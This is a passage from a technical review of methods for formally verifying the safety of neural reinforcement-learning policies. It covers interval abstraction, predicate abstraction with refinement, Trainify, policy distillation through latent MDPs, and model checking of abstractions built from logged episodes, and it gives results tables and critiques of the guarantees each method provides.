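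The bound also depends on the shape of the regions. In a toy system, a position $x$ changes by $v$ at each step and $v$ then changes sign, so every state returns to where it started after two steps. Initially, $x$ is between 0 and 1 and $v$ is between −1 and 1. A rectangle gives the ranges of $x$ and $v$ but no link between them, so the tool has to allow for every combination, and the range of $x$ grows by 1 in both directions at every step. After ten steps the rectangle extends from −10 to 11 in $x$, while the real positions are again between 0 and 1. An octagon also limits $x+v$ and $x-v$, so it describes the reachable states of this system exactly.

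Bacci and Parker tested three tasks on a four-core desktop computer with a time limit of three hours. In the first, the agent hits a ball with a paddle and fails if the ball stops bouncing. In the second, it controls the speed of a car following another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. In the third, it keeps a pendulum upright. Each network had two hidden layers, with 32 neurons per layer for the ball task and 64 for the other two. In the table, "merged" means the tool absorbed new regions into earlier ones that contained them, which saves time but can loosen the bound.

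| Task | Steps | Regions | Abstract states | Upper bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, narrow range of starts | 20 | rectangles, merged | 411 | 0 | 1 min |
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | rectangles, merged | 7,796 | 63% | 30 min |
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | rectangles | 23,337 | 0.6% | 91 min |
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | octagons, merged | 6,273 | 0 | 33 min |
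| Cruise control | 7 | octagons, threshold 0.5 | 5,895 | 12% | 52 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons, threshold 0.33 | 16,899 | 3.1% | 152 min |
| Pendulum | 6 | rectangles, threshold 0.5 | 16,695 | 5.7% | 69 min |

In the rows for the wide range of starts, the bound was 63% with merged rectangles, but with merged octagons the tool proved in about the same time that the ball cannot stop within 20 steps. The 63% therefore came entirely from the abstraction, so a high bound does not show that the agent is unsafe. More flexible shapes did not always help. Bacci and Parker also tried polygons whose sides follow the network's decision boundaries. In one part of the cruise-control task, these needed 25 regions where rectangles needed 450, but combined with merging they gave bounds of about 50%. Bacci and Parker suspect that the large regions eventually overlapped with the unsafe ones.

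The horizons are short, and most are the longest that the tool could handle within the time limit. In the cruise-control task, one permitted start state puts the agent's car 3 metres behind the other and 4 metres per second faster. Braking reduces its speed by only 1 metre per second each second, so it would need a gap of 8 metres to slow to the other car's speed. It will therefore collide after about 0.84 seconds, whatever the policy does. A bound of 3.1% can be valid for that start state only if all seven steps together take less time than that.

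*Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) applies two related techniques to Cart-Pole. The first computes failure probabilities for agents whose actuators sometimes fail to carry out the chosen action. The maximum probabilities were close to zero for large parts of the state space. For comparison, listing every state to three decimal places became impractical after six steps, taking more than five hours. The second technique does not use probabilities and covers an unlimited number of steps. It computes the reachable regions step by step until a step adds nothing new, after which no later step can add anything either. If none of these regions is unsafe, the agent will remain safe at every future step.

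Later work has not removed the limit on the horizon. Marzari and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that the over-approximation in these methods grows with the number of steps, and that splitting regions to counter it limits the size of problem the methods can handle. Of the work in this line that *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) lists, the newest, by Yang and colleagues (2025), also analyses a finite number of steps.

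### Groups defined by yes-or-no statements

Predicate abstraction instead groups states using predicates, which are statements about the state that are either true or false, such as "$x \ge 5$" or "$x \le y$". Two states belong to the same group if every predicate has the same truth value in both. With $m$ predicates there are up to $2^m$ groups, although many combinations of truth values are impossible (no state has $x \ge 5$ but not $x \ge 3$).

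Vinzent and Hoffmann (2021), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, applied this to neural policies in tasks whose variables are whole numbers within fixed limits. For every pair of groups $A$ and $B$ and every action $a$, their tool asks a solver whether there is a state with

$$s \in A, \qquad \pi(s) = a, \qquad T(s,a) \in B,$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the state to which the action leads. If there is, the abstract model gets a transition from $A$ to $B$. The tool starts with the groups that contain start states and follows the transitions outward. If it runs out of new groups without meeting an unsafe one, the policy is safe for episodes of any length.

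The condition $\pi(s)=a$ is the slowest to check, because the solver has to account for every neuron. The tool therefore runs two easier checks first. The first leaves out the network and tests whether the environment permits a step from $A$ to $B$. The second includes the network but lets the variables take fractional values, so that the tool can use Marabou, one of the verifiers that check single decisions. If either check rules out the step, there is no transition. Otherwise, the tool can run the exact check or simply add the transition, since an extra transition may cause a false alarm but never a false proof.

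Vinzent and Hoffmann measured running time and false transitions in Racetrack, where a car with nine possible accelerations drives across a grid of 35 by 12 squares. Their networks had two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. They did not examine whether the policies were safe. Allowing fractional values added very few false transitions. The running time depended only weakly on the number of start states, since going from 100 random start states to as many as 1,000 increased the number of reachable groups only slightly. This is an advantage over running the policy from each start state in turn.

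The number of predicates mattered more. In a 2022 follow-up paper of the same title by Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, running times were shortest with a medium number of predicates. With few predicates, the groups are large and the solver has to consider the network's behaviour over a wide range of inputs. Adding predicates makes each question easier but creates far more groups. The researchers had chosen the predicates by hand, and *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) criticised the method for the extra work this creates.

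### Learning from spurious counterexamples

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a technique from software verification. Their tool starts with no predicates, so all states form one group, and repeats the following steps:

1. Search the abstract model for a path from a start group to an unsafe group. If there is none, the policy is safe.
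2. Ignore the network and check whether the environment permits the path's sequence of actions from some start state to an unsafe one. If it doesn't, the path is spurious. The tool identifies the condition that fails and adds predicates that track it back to the start of the path. For instance, if the condition is "$x \ge 5$" and the last action before it adds 1 to $x$, the tool also adds "$x \ge 4$".
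3. Otherwise, take one concrete episode that fits the path and run the network on each of its states. If the network picks the required action every time, this is a real failure and the policy is unsafe.
4. If the network picks a different action somewhere, add a predicate that separates the state in question from another state of its group, in which the network does pick the required action. Then start again.

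The last step handles failures that the environment would allow and only the network's decision prevents, a problem that ordinary programs do not have. Suppose the path requires "right" from a group of states with $x$ between 0 and 10, but in the episode $x$ is 4 and the network picks "left". The solver had found that the network picks "right" at $x = 7$, so the tool adds the predicate "$x < 7$". If the network actually switches at 5, the group with $x < 7$ still contains both "left" and "right" states, and the tool may need another round. With several variables, the network's boundary can run at any angle, and the tool approximates it with predicates about one variable at a time.

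Step 3 checks only one episode, so it can miss a real failure in another episode with the same actions. Ruling that out directly would require a solver query with one copy of the network for every step of the path, and the difficulty grows quickly with the path's length. Vinzent and colleagues proved that the tool still either proves the policy safe or finds a real failure after finitely many rounds, because every round separates at least two states that were in the same group and the number of states is finite.

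The number of refinements, though finite, can be very large. The proof does not rule out refinement continuing until every state is in its own group, at which point the abstraction saves nothing. The proof does not apply to tasks with continuous variables, because they have infinitely many states.

Vinzent and colleagues tested 27 trained policies, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and allowed 12 hours per policy. In the tasks with blocks, a state is unsafe if too many blocks lie on the table. In the 8-puzzle, certain tile positions are unsafe. In Transport, a truck has to deliver packages across a bridge with limited capacity. Block and tile moves can fail, and the tool treats every failure as possible, however unlikely. The table shows a selection of the results.

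| Task | Neurons per hidden layer | Predicates | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 19 | safe | 9 seconds |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 20 | safe | 82 seconds |
| 4 blocks, policy considers move costs | 64 | 29 | safe | 7.0 hours |
| 8 blocks | 16 | 64 | safe | 8.1 hours |
| 8 blocks | 64 | 14 at time-out | undecided | 12 hours |
| 8-puzzle | 16 | 50 | unsafe | 4.7 minutes |
| 8-puzzle | 64 | 128 | safe | 11.7 hours |
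| Transport | 32 | 39 | unsafe | 64 seconds |

The tool proved 14 policies safe, found real failures in 6 and reached no verdict on 7. Running times are hard to predict. With four blocks and the larger network, the proof took about 300 times as long when the policy took move costs into account. Vinzent and colleagues put the practical limit at around 80 predicates, with exceptions such as the 8-puzzle, which used 128. Without a heuristic that steers the search towards groups resembling unsafe ones, the tool solved seven fewer cases.

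The researchers also translated the policies into the input language of nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker. None of its algorithms proved any of the policies safe, but in three of the six unsafe cases it found the failure at least ten times faster than the new tool. The unsafe paths were only one to four steps long, and direct search does well on such short paths. An assessor who mainly wants to find a short failure has little reason to build an abstraction first.

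Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) extended the method in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* by looking for predicates that better fit the particular policy. Jain and colleagues (2024, cited in *VESPA*, 2026) extended it to policies made of many decision trees. Trainify, a framework from 2022, brings the refinement loop into training.

### Adding probabilities to the predicates

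Rejecting a policy because it could possibly fail suits some requirements but not others. If a gust of wind can push a cart off the track once in a billion episodes, the 2023 tool classifies the policy as unsafe, even though it easily meets a requirement that the failure probability be at most 1%. The tool that Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann published in March 2026 checks whether the failure probability stays below a given limit. Unlike Bacci and Parker's method, it sets no deadline. It allows random environments and assumes the worst case for events whose probability is unknown.

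The abstract transitions change only modestly, with an action now leading from a group to several groups, each with its own probability. Refinement becomes much harder because a counterexample is now a whole set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. Such a set can be spurious even if every path in it is real.

For example, suppose the limit is 10% and the abstract model has two paths from the start group to an unsafe group, each with a probability of 8%. Their combined probability of 16% exceeds the limit. But if one path is possible only from start state $s_1$ and the other only from $s_2$, the risk is 8% from either state and the policy meets the requirement. The tool then adds predicates that separate $s_1$ from $s_2$.

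To find such cases, the tool collects abstract paths from most to least likely and discards those that the environment or the network makes impossible. It then calculates how much of the remaining probability a single start state can account for. An exact answer would require an optimiser that can handle neural networks, and few tools support that. The tool therefore uses a partial check, which accepts a counterexample as real only after finding one start state from which the policy follows all the paths the counterexample needs.

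Unlike the interval method, the tool can also bound the failure probability from both above and below, by repeating the procedure with different limits. Vinzent and colleagues report non-trivial bounds for probabilistic versions of their earlier tasks, and existing probabilistic model checkers solved hardly any of these tasks. The tasks still have whole-number variables and fairly simple networks, so the result does not directly help with a pendulum or a car.

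### The weights and the environment model

Both methods are white-box because their solvers need the network's weights to prove a claim about every state in a region, including states that nobody has tried. An assessor with only Q-values or action probabilities can evaluate the network at any number of points, but these evaluations, like Bacci and Parker's random samples, can only underestimate how much the policy varies within a region. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) avoids the need for weights as COOL-MC does, by querying the policy in each reachable state of a known MDP.

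All of these methods also need a model of the environment that a program can analyse. The predicate method requires each action to change the variables by a linear formula. Bacci and Parker's tool accepts more complicated equations by dividing the range into small intervals and enclosing the curve in each. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) instead trains a small neural network to approximate the environment's dynamics and uses a solver to certify a bound on the network's error. The abstract model is the network plus any disturbance up to that bound. It contains every behaviour of the original equations, so if the abstract model is safe, the original system is too.

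That certificate compares one model with another, so, as with COOL-MC, the guarantee holds only if the equations describe the real world correctly. In the bouncing-ball task, the proof assumes that the ball loses exactly 10% of its energy at each bounce, so it does not cover a softer ball that loses 15%. The cruise-control bound assumes that the car in front never changes speed. If that car brakes, the agent may enter states that the abstract model does not contain, and the bound of 3.1% no longer applies, even though the calculation was correct.

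An assessor who is unsure about the environment can widen the model, for example by letting the car in front brake at any rate up to some maximum. The proof then covers every driver who stays within that range. But the regions also grow faster, because each step has to include all the possible speeds of both cars. The analysis with octagons already took two and a half hours for seven steps with a car in front that never braked.

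## Can the agent be replaced by one that is easier to check?

The methods in the previous section check a finished agent, whose network may behave differently at different points within a region. A developer can instead build an agent that is easy to check. One way is to train it on abstract states from the start, so that it acts the same way throughout each region. The other is to train an ordinary agent and then distil it, which means training a simpler policy to imitate it. In both cases the guarantee applies to the new agent, not to the ordinary network it replaces.

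### Training on boxes

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) divides the range of every state variable into intervals, which splits the state space into boxes. For each variable, the network receives only the lower and upper ends of the current interval, so it must choose the same action everywhere in a box. Training is otherwise unchanged and uses standard learning algorithms.

The verifier therefore needs only black-box access to the agent, because a single query per box gives the action for every state in it. The verifier still needs the environment's equations, which Jin and colleagues assume are deterministic.

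Their running example is Mountain Car, in which a car has to get from a valley to a hilltop at position 0.45. The state consists of the position $p$ and the velocity $v$. With the force $a$ that the agent chooses, the next state is

$$p' = p + v, \qquad v' = v + a - 0.0025\cos(3p).$$

The property is that the car eventually reaches the hilltop, whatever path it takes. One round of the loop goes as follows:

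1. Train the agent on the current boxes.
2. Starting from the initial box, query the network for the action, calculate the range of positions and velocities after one step, and add a transition to every box that this range overlaps. Do the same for each newly reached box.
3. Run a model checker on the result. If all the properties hold, stop.
4. Otherwise, take the box in which a property fails, halve it along the variables that the property mentions, and return to step 1.

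Suppose a box covers positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02, and the network's action there is 0.001. After one step the position is between 0 and 0.22 and the velocity between −0.0015 and 0.0189. (The paper gives −0.0035 to 0.0165 for the velocity, presumably a slip, since this does not follow from its formula.) If the neighbouring boxes have the same size, this range overlaps four boxes, including the one the car started in. The model therefore contains a path on which the car stays in that box forever and never reaches the hilltop.

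No real car could follow that path. Every step inside the box lowers the velocity by at least 0.001, so the car must leave within 20 steps. Trainify does not check whether a counterexample is spurious. It splits the box at position 0.1, because the property involves only the position, and retrains.

The split does not help in this example. The slowest cars in each half stay where they are for one step and the fastest keep a positive velocity, so the rectangle enclosing all the successors overlaps the same half again, however narrow that half is. To remove this path, the grid must have narrow velocity intervals from the start. Jin and colleagues accept that spurious counterexamples lead to extra rounds, but argue that the finer boxes at least improve the agent's performance.

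Vinzent and colleagues' proof that refinement ends does not apply to Trainify, because the states are continuous and the policy changes in every round.

### Results on six control tasks

Jin and colleagues trained two agents for each network and task, one with Trainify and one in the ordinary way. They checked the ordinary agents with Verisig 2.0, a tool that computes a set containing every state a system can reach under a neural controller. In tasks B1 and B2, the agent has to steer a small nonlinear system into a target region. The Tora task uses a cart on a spring with a rotating arm.

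| Task | Properties | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | reaches the hilltop | proved |
| | moves faster than 0.02 near position 0.2 | not supported by Verisig |
| Pendulum | angle stays within 90 degrees | not supported |
| Cart-Pole | cart and pole stay within limits for a set number of steps | not supported; 12 violations in simulation |
| B1 | reaches the target; stays in the safe region | both proved |
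| B2 | reaches the target | undecided; 27 and 23 violations in simulation |
| | stays in the safe region until then | not supported |
| Tora | stays within limits for a set number of steps | proved |

Some tasks had two network sizes, which makes 16 combinations of network and property. Trainify proved all 16, and simulation found no violations. Verisig proved 8.

Those totals overstate Trainify's advantage. Trainify retrains an agent until the properties hold, so any agent it reports has necessarily passed, while the ordinary agents were not retrained. Six of the eight missing proofs are missing because Verisig cannot express the properties. The violations in simulation are stronger evidence, since they show that three of the ordinary agents broke their requirements.

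Trainify's proof times hardly depend on the network. For the hilltop property, going from 16 to 200 neurons per layer raised its time from 27 to 29 seconds, while Verisig's rose from 46 seconds to about an hour. However, Verisig was faster on B1, and Cart-Pole took Trainify 54 minutes. These times are averages per round, and Jin and colleagues do not report how many rounds each task needed, so the total time is unknown. Per round, training took between about half and about twice as long as ordinary training.

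The agents lost little reward by acting on boxes. Over 100 episodes, Trainify's agents earned more than the ordinary ones in four of ten cases, the same in four and less in two. Most differences were tiny. Both lower results were on B2, where the reward was about 12% worse (−29 against −26, and −27 against −24), but the ordinary agents sometimes missed the target there.

To measure robustness, Jin and colleagues added random noise, at 200 increasing levels, to the state the agent observes. The reward fell more slowly for Trainify's agents as long as the noise was fairly small, because a slightly wrong reading often lies in the same box as the true state. Zhang adds in *Abstraction-Based Training and Verification of Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) that the probability of staying in the same box can be calculated from the grid alone and rises with the size of the boxes. Larger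 boxes also make the agent less precise, so the developer has to trade precision against robustness.

The safety proof does not cover this noise because it assumes that the agent always identifies its box correctly. A reading that falls into the neighbouring box can trigger an action that the model does not contain for the agent's actual state.

*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to compute all the states an agent can reach. It inserts a fixed layer that rounds the state to its box before passing it to the rest of the network. In the paper's motivating example, the white-box tool Polar analysed an ordinary network, and its error margin for the chosen action grew from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth. The margin for the environment's equations grew only from ±0.17 to ±0.46.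 The rounding layer removes the error in the action, because the action in each box is known exactly.

This approach works only in tasks with few variables, because a uniform grid leads to state explosion here too. Refining the grid only along the variables in the property slows the growth in the number of boxes, but the starting grid still has to cover the other variables. Zhang lists high-dimensional systems and random environments as open problems.

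### Distilling a trained agent

Distillation does not require the environment's equations. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) runs a trained agent in a simulator and uses its episodes to learn a small model of the environment and a new policy that acts on the model's states. The method is based on a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) replaces the variational part with a better training objective.

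In the 2023 version, an encoder network $\phi$ turns each concrete state into a string of bits, and each possible string is one abstract state, called a latent state. Cart-Pole uses nine bits, which gives 512 latent states. Three of the bits are labels that the encoder copies instead of learning, and they record whether the cart is too far out, whether the pole leans too far, and whether the episode is restarting. A safe state therefore never shares a latent state with an unsafe one. The other six bits are learned, which leaves 64 latent states for all the safe states in an episode.

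Other networks learn to predict the reward and the next latent state, and another serves as the new policy. This policy chooses actions using only the bits, so it treats all states in a group the same way, as Trainify's agents do. In tasks with continuous actions, it picks from a small set of learned actions.

Two errors determine how well the model fits the environment. The reward loss $L_R$ is the average difference between the real reward and the predicted one. The transition loss $L_P$ compares where the real environment goes next with where the model predicts it will go:

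$$L_R = \mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\xi}\,\big|R(s,a)-\bar R(\phi(s),a)\big|, \qquad L_P = \mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\xi}\; D\big(\phi P(\cdot\mid s,a),\ \bar P(\cdot\mid \phi(s),a)\big).$$

Symbols with a bar belong to the model, and $\phi P$ is the real distribution over next groups. $D$ is the largest difference between the model's probability and the real probability for any set of groups. The average is over $\xi$, the long-run distribution of states and actions when the new policy acts in the real environment.

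In a deterministic simulator, each step leads to only one group, so $D$ is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to that group. A transition loss $L_P$ of 0.4 therefore means that the model gives the correct next group an average probability of 60%.

During training, the program reduces these two losses together with the reconstruction error and the distance between the distribution of states that the original agent visits and the distribution that the new policy visits in the model. Reducing this distance makes the new policy imitate the original agent. Delgrange and colleagues define the distance as the smallest total, over all ways of moving probability to turn one distribution into the other, of each amount moved multiplied by how far it moves. This is the Wasserstein distance, which gives the method its name.

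This design avoids two weaknesses of the earlier version. That version's training tended to collapse, with the encoder putting every state into a single group, and preventing this took a long preparatory phase. In Cart-Pole, the earlier version began distillation only after 400,000 steps, whereas the policy that Delgrange and colleagues selected from the new method came from step 120,000. They report that distillation is up to 10 times faster with the new method.

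The old model's second weakness was that it predicted each bit independently. Suppose a step leads to the goal half the time and to an unsafe state otherwise. Predicting the bits independently would give a 25% chance of reaching both at once and a 25% chance of reaching neither. The new model predicts the bits one after another, each depending on those before it.

### From small losses to a bound

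The losses limit how far a result computed on the model can be from the truth. Let $V(s)$ be the discounted probability that the new policy fails from state $s$ in the real environment, and $\bar V(\phi(s))$ the same quantity in the model. "Discounted" means that a failure after $t$ steps counts as $\gamma^t$ instead of 1. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\xi}\,\big|V(s)-\bar V(\phi(s))\big| \;\le\; \frac{L_R+\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

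This bound comes from comparing the environment and the model as they run side by side from matching states. At each step, they diverge with an average probability of at most $L_P$. After that, the model's predictions may all be wrong, but a divergence at step $t$ can change the discounted failure probability by at most $\gamma^t$. Summing $\gamma L_P + \gamma^2 L_P + \cdots$ gives $\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)$. The formula includes the reward loss because it also covers properties that involve rewards.

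The losses are averages over infinitely many states, so the assessor cannot compute them exactly and instead estimates them by running the new policy in the simulator and averaging the recorded errors. For errors between 0 and 1, about 15,000 independent samples are enough to be 95% confident that the true average is at most 0.01 above the sample mean, however many states the environment has. Delgrange and colleagues call such estimates "probably approximately correct", meaning that the upper limit on the true average holds with high probability. A different set of samples could give a different limit.

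The final step is the time-to-failure check, in which a program works backwards through the model from the failure states to compute the discounted probability that an episode ends in failure. In Cart-Pole, failure means that the cart passes 1.5 units or the pole passes 0.15 radians before the episode restarts. In Mountain Car and Acrobot (a two-part arm that has to swing its tip above a line), it means not reaching the goal in time. In Lunar Lander, it means not landing safely, and in Pendulum, it means ending the episode outside the safe region.

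Delgrange and colleagues report the losses and failure values below for $\gamma = 0.99$. The bound in the fifth column follows from the formula above.

| Task | Latent states | Reward loss | Transition loss | Bound on the average error | Discounted failure probability in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 512 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 40 | 3.2% |
| Mountain Car | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.38 | 39 | 0 |
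| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.65 | 68 | 0.2% |
| Lunar Lander | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.13 | 15 | 7.0% |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.54 | 56 | 3.5% |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so a bound of 15 or 68 excludes nothing. Guaranteeing an average error of at most one percentage point at this discount factor would require a transition loss of about 0.0001, roughly 4,000 times smaller than in Cart-Pole. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the zero found in the learned model for Mountain Car also holds in the original environment.

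The models are probably much more accurate than the bounds can prove. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the discounted reward that the model predicts from the start with the average that the new policy earned in the simulator. These totals can range from −50 to 50, and the difference was 3.7 for Cart-Pole and 0.04 for Lunar Lander. However, a model can predict reward well and still fail to predict a rare crash.

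Discounting also lowers the figures in the failure column. A failure at step 200 is weighted by $0.99^{200}$, or about 0.13. If all of Cart-Pole's failures came then, a discounted value of 3.2% would correspond to an undiscounted probability of 24% in the model. To check a requirement such as "at most 1% within 100 steps", an assessor would need to compute the undiscounted probability of failure within that deadline.

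### Average accuracy and rare failures

Even with much smaller losses, the bound would limit only the average error over the states the new policy visits, not the worst-case error.

In the earlier example of the car with icy gates, the crash probability per gate is 1% on a dry road and 50% on an icy one. If one gate in 1,000 is icy and the model treats every gate as dry, the transition loss is 0.49 at an icy gate but about 0.0005 averaged over all gates. The model would have a very low average loss and still underestimate the crash probability on ice by a factor of 50.

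The average error also limits the error in any single state, but this limit gets weaker as the state gets rarer. If the new policy spends a fraction $x$ of its time in a state, the error there can be as large as the average error divided by $x$. A state that takes up one step in 10,000 may have an error 10,000 times the average. Delgrange and colleagues similarly bound how differently two states that share a latent state can behave, and their bound contains one over the probability of visiting each state. A good agent is seldom close to failure, so the guarantee is weakest in the states where an assessor most needs an accurate model.

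This also affects the failure probability from the start of an episode, the quantity that requirements usually limit. A fixed start state occurs once per episode. If episodes last 200 steps, it makes up about 0.5% of all steps, and the bound on the error in that state is about 200 times the bound on the average error.

Trainify's model is a sound abstraction, so its guarantee accounts for rare failures as fully as frequent ones. This requires someone to write down the environment's equations correctly. Distillation needs only a simulator, but it provides no evidence about situations that the policy did not encounter during sampling.

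### Which agent the guarantee covers

The bound applies only to the distilled policy. Delgrange and colleagues explain that it cannot apply to the original policy, because that policy needs the concrete state to choose an action and the model contains only bits. Following the original policy through the model would require running the real environment alongside it, which a model checker cannot do.

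To rely on the verification result, a developer therefore has to deploy the distilled policy together with its encoder. If the product keeps the original agent, verifying the distilled policy gives at most weak evidence about how the original behaves. The two may agree in almost every state but differ in the few that lead to a crash, because the distilled policy, like the original, learned mainly from common situations.

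The loss in performance seems to be small. Across five training runs per task, the distilled policies came close to the original reward and sometimes exceeded it. Delgrange and colleagues suggest that distillation can remove erratic behaviour, since the new policy must act similarly in states with nearly the same consequences. But each measurement averages 30 episodes, and an agent that fails in 1% of episodes would complete 30 without failing about 74% of the time. The results therefore indicate typical performance but cannot rule out rare failures. Policies that are very sensitive to noise, as in robotics simulations, were hard to distil.

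### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Later work on learned models has mostly extended what developers can build with them. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024; conference version 2025) combines distilled policies to guide an agent across a building with moving adversaries. In a grid of 9 rooms with 11 adversaries, the researchers trained one latent policy for each of the four directions in which the agent can leave a room, and estimated a bound on the transition loss for each. They could then reuse these policies in other buildings whose rooms have a similar structure. One difficulty is that the states in which the agent enters a room depend on the plan for the whole building, and the researchers don't have that plan when they train the room policies.

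*Deep SPI* (2025) trains the agent itself with the reward and transition losses. The method limits how far each update can move the policy and keeps the losses small, which guarantees, under its assumptions, that the agent does not get worse. On Atari games, which are far larger than Cart-Pole, it matched and often beat PPO, a standard training algorithm. However, the guarantee concerns the total reward, and *Deep SPI* leaves formal safety checks on the learned model to future work.

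In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) now criticises the practice of training an agent first and verifying it afterwards, which his own distillation method follows. When the environment or the goals change, the agent has to keep learning, and an earlier certificate no longer describes it. He wants verification to run during learning, as in Trainify, but on a learned model instead of known equations.

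Delgrange also describes current estimates of abstraction error as conservative and often static, because they assume a fixed distribution of data or a fully explored environment. In his example, a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut that appears to offer a high reward. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but its training data did not include the forklifts that drive there. He proposes estimating the model's error separately for each part of the environment and updating the estimate as data comes in, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the idea.

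## What does model checking show when the model is built from logged episodes?

Distillation needs a simulator that can run the new policy for as long as the developer likes, but an assessor may have little more than a log of the agent's past behavior. A program can group the logged states and count the moves between groups to build a small model, which a model checker can analyze like any other Markov chain. The result applies to the agent only if the log contains the relevant moves and the groups do not mix states that behave differently.

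In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) use Storm to check a model built from logged episodes. They then use a limited number of simulator runs to look for failures missing from the model.

### From a log to a readable graph

They group the states with CAPS, a tool that McCalmone, Le and colleagues (2022) built to explain agents to people without technical training. CAPS extends an idea from Topin and Veloso's *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, which summarised a policy as a Markov chain of abstract states.

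CAPS needs fewer than 500 logged timesteps. It adds artificial points spread evenly over the state space and trains a decision tree to separate them from the logged states. The tree's branches enclose the regions where logged states are dense, and each region becomes an abstract state. The clustering also uses the agent's action and its estimate of future reward, which makes CAPS a grey-box method.

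A taller tree produces more, smaller groups. CAPS chooses the height using a score that adds three terms: the graph's error in reproducing the agent's value estimates, how mixed the actions are within each group, and a penalty for the number of groups. The penalty keeps the graph small enough to read, but it can also merge states that verification needs to keep separate.

The transition probabilities are frequencies:

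$$\hat P(C,C') = \frac{\text{logged steps that start in } C \text{ and end in } C'}{\text{logged steps that start in } C}$$

The user also supplies simple statements such as "the cart is in the middle", and CAPS labels each group with the statements that hold for enough of its states. These labels help people read the graph. In a test on Mountain Car, 70% of crowd workers given a CAPS graph identified both the current abstract state and the agent's next action, compared with 16% for the next best kind of graph.

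For safety checks, Le and colleagues add a risk critic, a network that learns to predict the total safety cost that the agent will still incur:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,t}\; c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $c$ is the cost of an unsafe event, such as a collision, and is never negative. A group counts as unsafe if the critic's estimate for it passes a threshold. Storm then checks the property

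$$P_{\ge p}\,[\,\neg\text{unsafe}\ \ U\ \ \text{goal}\,],$$

which requires the agent to reach the goal, without entering an unsafe group on the way, with probability at least $p$. If the property fails, Storm returns a path through the graph. One example leads from the start to a group just left of a danger zone and from there into the zone. A developer can read this at a glance, which is not true of a list of coordinates.

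### Searching for what the graph missed

If Storm finds no violation, Le and colleagues do not conclude that the agent is safe, because the log may lack the episodes that matter. (Twenty random episodes of the car with two gates had a 12% chance of including no icy road.) They start a search instead:

1. Rank the logged states by estimated risk and start one run from each of the riskiest.
2. At every step, let the agent choose an action and have five networks each convert the state and action into a list of numbers. If the lists differ widely, the log probably contains little that resembles this situation.
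3. If the lists are similar, the situation is familiar. Alter the state in small steps, in the direction that makes the agent's value estimates less consistent from one step to the next, until it becomes unfamiliar or the number of alterations reaches a limit.
4. Ask the risk critic about the result. If its estimate passes a threshold, record a violation and end the run. Otherwise, take one step in the simulator and return to step 2.

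The third step uses the gradient of the agent's value network, and computing it normally requires the network's weights. An assessor with only Q-values could approximate the gradient by querying nearby states, but this would take extra queries for each variable.

Le and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In Navigation2 and Maze, an agent must reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. In Dosing, the agent chooses insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient every ten minutes for 24 hours and must keep blood glucose between 65 and 105 mg/dL. The search was limited to 100 episodes per task. They ran the search even where Storm had already found violations, and they repeated the Storm check with groups from k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns every state to the nearest of $k$ centres.

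| | Navigation2 | Maze | Dosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found by Storm, CAPS groups | 5 to 11 | 5 to 11 | 5 to 11 |
| Violations found by Storm, k-means groups | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Violations found by the guided search | 86 | 94 | fewer than 100 |
| Groups in which the graph keeps the agent's action, CAPS | 83% | 51% | 37% |
| The same for k-means | 60% | 36% | 25% |

The competing tool DRLFuzz, which searches by estimated risk without accounting for how well the log covers a region, found the most violations in Dosing (100). These were less varied than the violations found by the guided search, but in the two navigation tasks DRLFuzz's violations were more varied. DRLFuzz was also the fastest, taking 2.5 seconds for Navigation2.

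The percentages in the last two rows matter more for the proof than the counts. A graph that keeps the agent's action in 37% of its groups shows a different action in the other 63%. If mismatches were independent and all groups equally common, a path of two moves would match the agent's choices 69% of the time in Navigation2, 26% in Maze and 14% in Dosing. Storm's probabilities come from logged moves, so a wrong action label does not by itself make them wrong. But the mismatches indicate that many groups combine states in which the agent behaves differently, so the probabilities are averages over those states.

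Le and colleagues conclude from the comparison that CAPS suits verification better than k-means. The higher percentages support this, but the higher number of violations does so only if the violations are real, since a bad grouping can also create spurious counterexamples.

### Are the violations real?

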